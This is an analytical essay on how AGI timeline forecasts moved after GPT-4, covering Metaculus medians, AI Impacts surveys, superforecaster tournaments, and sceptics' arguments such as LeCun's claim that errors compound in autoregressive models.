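Legg thought language models lacked episodic memory, which lets a person hear a name once and remember it the next day. A language model can use whatever is in its current input, and it can learn slowly from trillions of tokens in training, but it can't learn something quickly and retain it. Legg expected the solution to be "architectural in nature", since the brain also uses a separate mechanism for fast learning.

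The other was creativity. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a famous move, the 37th of a game against a human champion. Legg explained that the program had rated the move unlikely but plausible, then searched possible continuations and found it was very good. GPT-4 and similar models could blend things people had already written, but he did not expect them to go truly beyond their training data without powerful search.

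Legg therefore had a short timeline for AGI but doubted that scaling language models would be enough to reach it. How serious his doubts were depends on whether search, one of the oldest methods in AI, counts as a fundamental new idea.

Legg later gave the same odds for 2028 but called the target "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he expected full AGI, which would include achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after that. Minimal AGI was close to his earlier target, since he had already told Patel that AGI meant the things people can typically do.

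### Three forecasters who had all seen GPT-4

In late 2023, three people who had each spent at least hundreds of hours on the question compared forecasts in *AI Timelines*. They estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people were then doing fully remotely. All three had seen GPT-4, but their median estimates differed by a factor of ten. Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI gave 4 years, Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy gave 13, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI gave 40.

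Much of the disagreement was about whether language models were missing anything important. In one reader's summary, Erdil worried that some pieces would not get "scaled away". Another critic named two missing pieces, long-term memory and the ability to explore and revise over a long project. Kokotajlo agreed that AGI would require progress on both, but thought that what the critic called hacky workarounds might be good enough after a few years of tinkering. His short timeline therefore assumed a lot of engineering on top of larger models, but not a fundamental discovery.

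Kokotajlo and Erdil also found a disagreement they could test. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who does not write code, thought that within four years AI assistants would probably be able to do the work of the engineers he needed to run his experiments. Erdil thought it would probably take more than 15 years. Three years later, language models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so Kokotajlo's forecast looks much better than Erdil's.

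In later comments on *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo said his median for AGI was still 2027, as it had been at the time of the debate. Cotra's timeline had become substantially shorter. The main reason she gave was progress made after GPT-4, when AI agents improved almost twice as fast as she expected on tasks that take a person a few hours. As evidence the other way, she noted that she had expected a usable assistant for booking flights and restaurants by then, and none had appeared.

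### OpenAI's own claims were modest

On the day of GPT-4's release, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it was "still flawed, still limited", and that it seemed more impressive on first use than after longer use. Executives seldom criticize their own new products, so the remark is more believable, although lowering expectations can also protect a company from disappointed customers.

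In April 2023 Sam Altman told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the era of ever larger models was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways. He was talking about parameter counts, which he compared to the race among chipmakers for higher clock speeds, rather than rejecting scaling altogether. Chinchilla had already shown that adding parameters was not the only way to scale. Altman's remark is compatible with expecting large gains from more computing power, but it does not support the idea that making GPT-4 bigger would be enough for AGI.

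### Why counting converts is misleading

| Person | Earlier view | Later view | Stated cause | Belief that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter | Hundreds of years | Perhaps 5 or 20 years (June 2023) | Chess, Go, translation and chatbots | Timeline |
| Yudkowsky | AGI needs further discoveries | Scaling has gone further than expected (March 2023) | GPT-4 | Sufficiency, in part |
| Caplan | AI will probably not get As on his exams by 2029 | It probably will (March 2023) | GPT-4's marks | Timeline for one skill |
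| Legg | 50% chance by 2028 | The same (October 2023) | None needed | Neither |
| Kokotajlo | Median of 2027 (late 2023) | The same | None needed | Neither |
| Cotra | Median of 13 years (late 2023) | Substantially shorter | Later progress by AI agents | Timeline |

These people are not a random sample of researchers. People who change their minds have something new to write about, and famous sceptics who do so attract attention. Branwen took an interest in Hofstadter's interview partly because so many people had cited Hofstadter's earlier criticisms. Researchers who expected slow progress in 2022 and still did in 2023 had much less reason to say so, unless they were already well known for that view, like LeCun and Marcus.

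Suppose 100 out of 1,000 researchers shorten their timelines. Half of those 100 say so publicly, while only 2% of the other 900 say publicly that they have not. A reader would find 50 researchers who had changed their minds and 18 who had not, and might conclude that about three-quarters of the field had changed its mind, when only a tenth had.

The same few cases also get repeated. Ajeya Cotra (2023), in *Language models surprised us*, quoted Hofstadter and Bengio as experts who had been surprised. She added that many academics had privately told her much the same, and that GPT-4's programming and reasoning had surprised many of them even after they had used ChatGPT. These conversations are useful because they include people who never spoke publicly, but those people were talking to a grantmaker known to be interested in AI timelines, and Cotra called the evidence anecdotal.

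Some of these accounts may also be unreliable because they depend on memory. Caplan published his forecast before GPT-4 took his exam, but Hofstadter's "hundreds of years" and Yudkowsky's expected discoveries are later recollections of their own views. People who have just had a shock may remember being more confident in their old views than they were. Cotra noted that AI researchers rarely register predictions, so most such memories can't be checked.

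## How far did forecasts of AGI move, and when?

Dated forecasts show how views changed without relying on people's memories. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median dates for AGI on two long-running questions moved about 17 and 26 years earlier between spring 2022 and spring 2023. Most of that change came before OpenAI released ChatGPT or GPT-4. AI researchers who answered surveys took longer to change their estimate, which was almost the same in mid-2022 as in 2016 but was 13 years earlier by October 2023.

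### How Metaculus arrives at a date

Anyone can join Metaculus and make forecasts. On a question about when something will happen, each forecaster spreads probability over the possible dates. Metaculus combines these forecasts into a "Community Prediction", giving recent ones more weight. The headline figure is the median, the date by which the community gives the event a 50% chance of having happened.

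The median forecast can move even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose five forecasters expect AGI in 2030, 2035, 2040, 2050 and 2060, so the median is 2040. If two newcomers forecast 2027 and 2028, the median falls to 2035. Recency weighting makes the effect larger because it counts the newcomers' forecasts more than the older ones.

The easier of the two AGI questions, usually called the weak one, is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). It requires a single system that can pass a simple Turing test, interpret ambiguous sentences, do well on the math section of the SAT, explore all 24 rooms of the 1980s Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, and explain its choices.

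Metaculus' strong question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a system to pass a harder, two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose the machine. The system must also answer expert-level questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and control a robot well enough to assemble a model car.

Neither target matches AGI closely. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that the strong question is too strict because it requires robotics, which lags behind other kinds of AI. The review also argues that the question is too lenient because it doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

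### The weak question

Metaculus's forecasts from early 2022 have to be pieced together from written accounts. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the medians from spring 2023 and a year earlier. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes the shape of the chart from 2020 to 2023. Rose Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the values as of 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. Chris_Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023) gives them as of ten days after GPT-4's release.

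| Date of forecast | Median for weak AGI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 or 2055 | The Decoder; Alexander |
| 2020, after GPT-3 | 2033 | Alexander |
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | The Decoder |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | Hadshar |
| 24 March 2023 | "A little over two years" away, so about mid-2025 | Chris_Leong |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | The Decoder |
| Mid-2025 | February 2027 | Metaculus |
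| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | Metaculus |
| Mid-2026 | June 2028 | Metaculus |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | Metaculus |

The median forecast was falling steeply in April 2022 and passed through 2036 on the way down. This is why some people writing that spring gave the date as 2036 rather than October 2042, though both values were right at the time.

The size of the fall depends on the starting date. After GPT-3, the forecast date dropped to about 2033, then rose back to about 2047 by October 2021. Alexander thought forecasters had added those years back "for approximately no reason". The date moved 14 years earlier between spring and October 2022, but about nine of those years only returned it to where it had been in 2020.

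Most of the forecasters Alexander quotes attributed the April 2022 drop to Google's PaLM. One wrote that Google could now improve its models on any language benchmark just by adding more chips, and that progress was "not blocked by theoretical breakthroughs anymore". This is close to the sufficiency claim, and is one of the few times a forecaster connected a new date to a belief about method. Another said PaLM's results were predictable from earlier scaling laws but removed some uncertainty about whether those laws would continue to hold.

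In May 2022 DeepMind published Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato was not especially good at most of these tasks, but it was relevant to a forecasting question that requires one system to do everything.

A third forecaster thought the sudden change was indefensible because the community had been far too slow beforehand. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, offered an explanation that fits this complaint. He wrote that people often change their forecasts because they have rethought the arguments, and that they do this around big announcements because everybody is discussing timelines. He himself returned to the question that spring after two years without forecasting on it.

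Newcomers probably contributed to the fall as well. In about a month around the April drop, the number of people forecasting on the weak question rose from 284 to 354. By spring 2023 it was 747, so most of the people behind the median forecast of January 2026 had joined within the past year. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. If newcomers were more optimistic than existing forecasters, some of the fall reflects who was forecasting. The median alone can't show how much, but comments Alexander collected show that at least some forecasters changed their minds.

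### The strong question

| Date of forecast | Median for strong AGI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 11 October 2022 | 2039 | Epoch AI |
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| 24 March 2023 | About ten years away, so about 2033 | Chris_Leong |
| Spring 2023 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| Late 2024 | January 2032 | Metaculus |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | Metaculus |
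| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| 26 October 2026 | November 2030 | Metaculus |
| Early December 2026 | April 2030 | Metaculus |

The forecast date for the strong question had also been drifting later during 2021. Gwern Branwen, commenting on Chris_Leong's post, found this odd because Branwen thought that year's research had kept supporting the case for scaling. Branwen thought the date began moving earlier around December 2021, before PaLM. Another reader replied that the data were too noisy to identify a month, but agreed that the date had dropped very steeply in early 2022, and thought it had stayed fairly flat since then.

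One reader fitted a straight line to the full history of forecasts and found that the predicted date was getting 5.5 years earlier each year. At that rate, it would have reached the present on 9 October 2025. For forecasts since the start of 2022 alone, the rate was 16 years per year, and the predicted date would have reached the present on 31 October 2023. Both dates have passed, and the question is still open. Forecasters had moved sharply once, but that did not imply they would keep moving at the same speed.

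### How much of the fall came before ChatGPT?

The 31 October 2022 values let us split the year's drop into two parts. Hadshar gives these values only as years, so the calculation below assumes the middle of each year.

| | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| Total fall | About 17 years | About 26 years |
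| Fall before ChatGPT | About 14 years (85%) | About 17 years (66%) |
| Fall afterwards | 2 to 3 years | 8 to 9 years |

GPT-4 cannot have caused the larger part of either fall, except perhaps through the few forecasters who had early access to it.

Counting how many years the forecast dates moved exaggerates the difference between the two periods, though. In October 2022 the date for weak AGI was less than six years away, so it could not have moved another 14 years closer. The proportional fall in the remaining wait is a fairer measure. For weak AGI, the wait fell from about 20 years to 6 before ChatGPT, and then to under 3. For strong AGI, it halved from about 35 years to 18 before ChatGPT, and halved again to 8.5 in the six months afterwards.

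Several things may explain why the strong date kept falling. It had further to fall, and the new models were good at things that only the strong question requires, such as answering expert-level questions in many fields. Their conversational ability also made a long Turing test look easier to pass. By contrast, ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave forecasters little evidence about Montezuma's Revenge. Some forecasters may also have been reacting late to PaLM, since they revise their forecasts only when they choose to. The number of forecasters on the strong question also grew, from 314 in October 2022 to 1,437 two years later.

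The eight-year fall also makes the change in probability sound larger than it was. On 11 October 2022, according to Epoch AI, the strong question's forecasters gave AGI a 29% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2039. Interpolating linearly gives about 33% by October 2031. In spring 2023 the forecasters put the chance by that date at 50%. The odds had moved from 2 to 1 against to even, as they should after evidence that is twice as probable if AGI will arrive by 2031 as if it will not. This moved the median so far because the forecast was very spread out, with the middle 80% of the probability running from 2025 to 2193.

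These figures cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of GPT-4, because OpenAI released both between the same two readings. The March and spring readings differ by about half a year on the weak question and more than a year on the strong one, so small changes may be noise.

Even with a daily record of forecasts, it would be hard to separate the effects of ChatGPT and GPT-4. ChatGPT's success made a stronger successor easier to expect, so some forecasters may have allowed for GPT-4 before its release. Others may have tried ChatGPT in December but not updated their forecasts until GPT-4 was in the news. One of Chris_Leong's readers thought that many people had ignored earlier reports of progress as hype, and were reacting months later to models they could finally try. Alexander concluded from the weak question's chart that neither release had affected the forecast much.

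The forecasts are also hard to reconcile with one another. Another of Chris_Leong's readers noticed that Metaculus gave a median of 42.6 months between weak AGI and superintelligence. A superintelligent system should be able to meet the strong AGI question's criteria, so strong AGI should also arrive within 42.6 months of weak AGI, yet the medians for weak and strong AGI were about eight years apart. The gap has narrowed, but on 26 October 2026 forecasters still expected superintelligence 28 months after weak AGI and strong AGI 38 months after it. Different people answered each question, which may explain some of the inconsistency.

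### What AI researchers said in 2022 and 2023

Metaculus forecasters choose to take part, and many follow AI closely. AI Impacts, a research group, instead surveys people who have recently published at leading machine-learning conferences. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which ran from June to August 2022, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 authors from two conferences. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* ran from 11 to 24 October 2023 with nearly identical questions. Invitations reached 18,459 authors from six conferences and journals, and AI Impacts offered each participant $50.

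| | 2016 | Mid-2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

In its survey, AI Impacts said that high-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It told participants to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. It also told them to assume that nothing seriously disrupted science.

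AI Impacts asked half of the participants for the years by which they thought this had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and the other half for the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%. That year is therefore not a typical respondent's answer. If one person sees a 90% chance of it happening by a given year and another sees a 10% chance, their average is 50%, although neither thinks the chances are even.

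*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, reports that the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, based on 1,714 answers. The 10% date moved only two years, from 2029 to 2027. Researchers in 2022 already thought very early arrival was possible, and a year later they thought arrival by mid-century was much more likely than before.

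The shift stands out against earlier surveys. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) first reported the 2022 result as 2059, which was 37 years away, compared with 45 years away in the 2016 survey. Six years had passed between the surveys, so the date itself had moved only two years earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that a separate group surveyed AI researchers in late 2019 and got 2060, using a slightly different definition. Among people who had also answered in 2016, the 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that this could have been chance.

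The 2022 survey began after Google had published PaLM and DeepMind had published Gato, the two models that Metaculus forecasters discussed most that spring. Researchers could have read about both, yet their combined estimate barely changed. This suggests that something after the summer of 2022 changed their minds. ChatGPT and GPT-4 are the obvious candidates, although the survey can't separate their effects from each other or from those of the many rival models that appeared in the same 14 months.

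Differences in who responded could also explain part of the 13-year change. AI Impacts recruited from more conferences in 2023 and paid participants, and in both years most of those invited did not respond. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were about 31% less likely than average to take part. AI Impacts found that seniority made little difference to how likely researchers thought an extremely bad outcome was, but this doesn't show whether seniority affected their timelines.

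The largest problem is the wording of the questions. AI Impacts asked another group when labour would be fully automated, meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet in 2023 the two groups' answers were 69 years apart, over five times the change between the surveys. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought carefully about the questions. Alexander takes such inconsistencies as a sign that many experts make up an answer on the spot.

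This is a good reason to distrust the year 2047, but a weaker reason to doubt that forecasts moved earlier. AI Impacts used the same wording in 2022 and 2023, so any bias from the wording should affect both surveys in much the same way. The expected wait also fell by a little over a third on both questions, from 38 years to 24 for high-level machine intelligence and from 142 to 93 for full automation.

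### Two groups that forecast just before GPT-4

Samotsvety is a team of forecasters with a strong record in forecasting contests, mostly on questions that are settled within a year. Eight of its members gave estimates on 21 January 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT's release and seven weeks before GPT-4's. They defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person who has better general knowledge than 95% of the population and can consult experts.

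On average, Samotsvety's members gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030 and a 63% chance by 2050. Eight members each gave a year by which they thought AGI was 50% likely. The median was 2038, but the average was 2041 because two members said 2050 and 2060.

The team's previous public estimate, from 2022, was a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042. The new figure for that date was about 50%, so the odds had roughly doubled before GPT-4 came out. The members attributed the change to having had more time to think, relying less on historical base rates, and using the latest systems a lot. They also mentioned Microsoft's talks about investing billions more in OpenAI. More money could bring AGI sooner even if scaling isn't sufficient, because it can also pay for research into new methods.

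In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, and 89 experts, most of whom did not specialise in AI. Participants worked in teams, wrote down their reasons, and could win prizes for good arguments. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October.

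About 33 superforecasters estimated when a single system would pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play. According to Hadshar, their median was 2060. The experts' median was 2046, and the nine AI specialists among them who answered had the same median.

On the same day, the Metaculus median for strong AGI was 2040. The strong question has the same requirements as the tournament's, except that it omits the Atari game and adds robotics, so Hadshar considers it the harder target. Yet the superforecasters put their easier target 20 years later than Metaculus put the harder one. Differences between groups were as large as the changes over time, so comparing one group's 2022 forecast with another group's 2023 forecast could show almost any trend.

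The teams' written reasons show that a forecast date is weak evidence of what the forecaster believed about scaling. Some participants expected scaling laws to hold. Others thought they might fail and make new breakthroughs necessary, or that training data would run out. The teams also considered whether wars would speed up AI or slow it down. A forecaster who thought scaling was sufficient but expected a major war to delay AI could give the same date as one who expected peace and a long search for a necessary breakthrough.

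After the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, the organisers sent participants a follow-up survey. This time AGI meant cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour, or that transformed the economy as much as such systems would. The 78 superforecasters who answered gave it a 13% chance by 2070, and the AI specialists gave it 20%. Yet 38% of the superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, when only 26% had given it at least an even chance by 2070.

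ChatGPT was released while the survey was open, but the results can't show its effect because the organisers had also changed the definition, stopped rewarding accuracy and stopped having forecasters work in teams.

### Where the forecasts stand in 2026

In early December 2026, the forecast on the strong Metaculus question was 15 April 2030, about ten years earlier than in October 2022. Nearly all of that change had happened by spring 2023. Since then the date has moved back and forth between 2030 and 2033, even though AI systems have become far more capable. It may have stayed in that range because progress after 2023 was roughly as fast as forecasters had come to expect.

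The weak question is less informative now, because its date depends partly on whether anyone demonstrates that a general-purpose model can finish a forty-year-old Atari game. The January 2026 date passed without a qualifying system, and on 26 October 2026 the median was 3 September 2027, close to where it had been four years earlier. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, thought in February 2026 that models had passed three of the four tests and only the Atari game remained. However, he credited the three passes to three different models, and the question requires one system to pass all four tests.

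On 26 October, forecasters on the weak question still put a quarter of the probability on dates before 23 September 2026. Some may have thought that a qualifying system already existed, but others had probably not updated their forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which it published in June 2026, defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The panel members forecast the year when most of them will agree that such a system exists.

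The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore only about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), though news reports can easily present 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. If AGI arrives before 2100, the experts gave a 75% chance that it does so by 2065, so their overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057.

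Superforecasters' dates have moved from 2060 in the tournament to 2047 here, although the new target looks harder because it covers almost all professional desk work. Superforecasters may still be too cautious. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions about AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most.

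The closest thing to a newer Samotsvety figure comes from Eli Lifland, who took part in the group's 2023 forecasting exercise. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They meant, roughly, that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They changed their forecast because of an estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

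## What did sceptics say scaling could not supply?

After seeing GPT-4, several well-known researchers still thought that scaling would not reach AGI. Some of their predictions were that language models would never do a certain thing, such as reason reliably. Others were that doing it would take more than a larger model trained in the same way. A later model that reasons reliably would disprove the first kind of prediction, but it would disprove the second only if scaling alone had been enough to produce it.

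### LeCun on text and the physical world

Yann LeCun held that AI needs a world model, which people and animals build mostly from their senses, and that text carries too little information to build one from. On 14 April 2023 he wrote that AI was still "missing something big", according to Lambert (2023), in *Is AI a danger to humanity or our salvation?*

LeCun later quantified the argument, and *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* checks his figures. A language model's training text runs to about 10^13 tokens, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. LeCun estimated that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second, so a child awake 16 hours a day would receive about 1.7 × 10^15 bytes by the age of four. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 40 times as much data as the training text.

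Another estimate of the optic nerve's capacity is ten times lower, which would cut the ratio to about four. Much of what the eye sends is also repetitive, since a room looks almost the same from one second to the next. The comparison shows that children receive a lot of data, but not that they get more useful information from it than a model gets from text.

Geoffrey Hinton rejected the idea that a system must act on the world to understand it. "That's awfully tough on astrophysicists," he told Lambert. "They can't act on black holes." His example shows that people can understand a particular thing without touching it. But astrophysicists have handled other objects all their lives, so it doesn't show that a system without senses could understand anything. Hinton also conceded that manipulating objects changes a person's understanding of them a great deal. LeCun's claim was weaker than the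 one Hinton attacked. In an interview transcribed by HackerNoon, LeCun said intelligence needs grounding in some reality, which could be simulated.

Chalmers (2023) traced the dispute over sensory grounding back to Thomas Aquinas, who held that nothing is in the mind that was not first in the senses. Chalmers made this connection in *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, his slides for a debate at New York University ten days after GPT-4's release.

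Developers now train leading models on images, and often sound and video, as well as text, which makes LeCun's claim harder to test. A report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, supports part of his case (AAAI, 2025). It argued that a system can't learn how to act by passively reading text or watching video. But it also said that a body, though sufficient for learning about cause and effect, is "not strictly necessary".

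### LeCun on errors that compound

LeCun's other argument was against autoregressive models, which write one token at a time. In a slide at the same New York debate, he called them "doomed".

Suppose that each new token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If the risk is the same for every token, the errors are independent, and nothing written later can repair one, then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is:

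P = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% per token (e = 0.01), an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), and an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 0.004% of the time. Miranda (2026) explains in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the chance falls to one half at a length of roughly 0.69/e, which is about 70 tokens for an error rate of 1% and 700 for 0.1%. Better training could lower e, but making errors ten times rarer would only let answers grow ten times longer before they failed as often. LeCun concluded that training could reduce the problem but never remove it.

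The algebra is correct, so the argument depends on its assumptions.

### Can a model correct its errors?

A commenter in the 2023 forum discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* replied that a model working through a problem in writing can give a wrong estimate and then correct it. The chance of a correct final answer can then rise as the text gets longer.

Even a modest ability to recover from errors makes a large difference. Miranda suggests treating the model as moving between two states, on track and off track. Suppose that at each token it has a 1% chance of going off track if it is on track, and a 10% chance of returning if it is off track. Over a long answer it will be on track about 91% of the time (0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01)), and this share does not shrink as the answer grows.

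One of LeCun's defenders in the discussion doubted that language models could recover from mistakes so easily, because training data made up of good text contains few examples of people correcting the kinds of mistake that models make. After such a mistake, a model has to continue a text unlike any it was trained on. The defender expected the most trouble with kinds of writing that leave out false starts, such as scientific papers.

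The same person had GPT-4 play against a strong chess program, and told GPT-4 to analyse the position and check that each move was legal. GPT-4 played 24 legal moves, then tried to capture with a rook it no longer had and declared the move legal. This is one game, but it shows that asking GPT-4 to check its work did not always expose a mistake.

### Are the errors independent?

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a simple task. They gave models a dictionary in which each five-letter word had a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models almost always got the first step right, but within 15 turns even the best model answering directly had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

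The error rate rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers altered the record of a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100. A likely reason is that a model trained to produce the most probable continuation of a text will follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

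Larger models could keep a correct total for more turns, but even those with over 200 billion parameters made more mistakes when the record contained wrong answers. The reasoning models tested were just as accurate even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

So errors are not independent, but for ordinary language models this can make accuracy fall faster than LeCun's formula implies. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accuracy on repetitive tasks stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then fell faster than an exponential curve. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (2026), Raju and Netrapalli attribute such failures to small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens. These errors add up until they cross a threshold. A formula with only two adjustable numbers predicted the accuracy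 of three models well on a variety of tasks. Raju and Netrapalli offer their explanation as an alternative to the view that models fail on long tasks because their reasoning collapses.

### Does every token carry the same risk?

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens are easy to predict because grammar and the surrounding words nearly determine them. They cite a measurement in which about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended much on distant context. If only those 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each carry a 1% risk of error, the chance of a correct answer is 40%, compared with 0.004% if every token carries that risk. But they describe their theory as a synthesis of other people's findings, and nobody has measured all its quantities together on one benchmark.

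Engineers can also reduce errors without changing the model, by running each step several times and taking the majority answer. If a model gets 1% of steps wrong, at least two of three independent attempts at a step will be wrong only 0.03% of the time, which raises the chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly from 0.004% to 74%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used a more elaborate voting system to solve a 20-disk puzzle in over a million steps without a mistake. Voting works when a task divides into small steps with clear answers, but most work does not divide this way.

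LeCun had allowed for additions like these. According to *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* (2023), he was criticising autoregression on its own, and adding a planner or a chain of thought to a language model could solve the problem. In 2024 he called the independence of errors a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). He was still calling auto-regressive LLMs "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

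The formula failed to predict how much work a model could do correctly. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5, a 2025 reasoning model, could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. If the formula held, that accuracy would mean about one error in 10,000 steps.

Models have improved similarly on harder work. The research group METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task would take a human if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the measure to 228 tasks. GPT-4 has a horizon of about 4 minutes on these tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026, has one of 14 and a half hours. At an 80% success rate, their horizons fall to 37 seconds and about an hour. LeCun was therefore right that long tasks are harder to complete reliably, but wrong that this would keep language models from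 doing them.

### Marcus on false statements and unreliable reasoning

Before GPT-4's release, Gary Marcus guaranteed in Communications of the ACM that "minds will be blown", but he also expected a model that nobody could trust.

Marcus's *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, published in October 2023, is a line-by-line reply to a CBS interview with Hinton. Its examples include a chatbot that made up a 220 to 215 vote electing Liz Cheney Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and another that answered that two pounds of feathers weigh less than one pound of bricks. Models could also state that Tom Cruise's mother was Mary Pfeiffer but fail to infer that her son was Tom Cruise.

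Marcus thought language models lacked explicit rules, as the Cruise example shows. A program with the rule "if x is y's mother, then y is x's child" gets every such case right, even for new names. A network that has only learned which words tend to follow "Tom Cruise's mother is" may have learned nothing about which words follow "Mary Pfeiffer's son is". Marcus also argued that models could not check their statements against their own store of information, so larger ones would still make things up.

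Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI thought that reinforcement learning with human feedback would gradually eliminate false statements. LeCun thought it would not be enough because the design was at fault, according to Turing Post's summary of a March 2023 article. *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will …* (O'Brien, 2023) reported that the doubts had spread by August. Lambert reported that Hinton agreed that removing every error was "more or less impossible" but pointed out that people also fill gaps in their memories with plausible inventions. Hinton expected later systems to correct themselves.

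Marcus was right that language models would keep stating falsehoods with confidence, as they still sometimes do in late 2026. He was less right about reasoning. Models now solve mathematical problems far beyond most people's ability, which they couldn't do if their reasoning were as unreliable as it was in 2023. Whether they needed symbolic machinery to do this depends on whether the software tools they use count as such.

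### Chomsky on prediction and explanation

Noam Chomsky, the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull argued in The New York Times on 8 March 2023, six days before GPT-4's release, that language models can describe and predict but not explain, because they work by finding correlations in enormous amounts of data. Somebody who had merely seen many apples fall could predict, "The apple will fall if I open my hand." An explanation adds a cause, gravity, and so also implies what would happen in cases nobody has seen, and what could not happen. They added that a child, unlike a language model, works out the grammar of a language from very little data.

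Hinton disagreed in the CBS interview, saying that predicting the next word really accurately requires understanding the sentence. Marcus replied that a program with a big enough database could do "a half decent job" by finding the most similar sentence and copying what came next. Both can be right, because they were talking about different levels of accuracy. Copying works for common sentences but fails when the right continuation depends on a new combination of facts.

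Hinton tested GPT-4 with a riddle. He told it that the rooms in his house were white, blue or yellow, that yellow paint fades to white within a year, and that he wanted every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 told him to repaint only the blue rooms and warned that painting the yellow ones would waste resources. Marcus objected that Hinton and his interviewer ignored the many published cases in which models failed, and a single riddle does not answer that objection.

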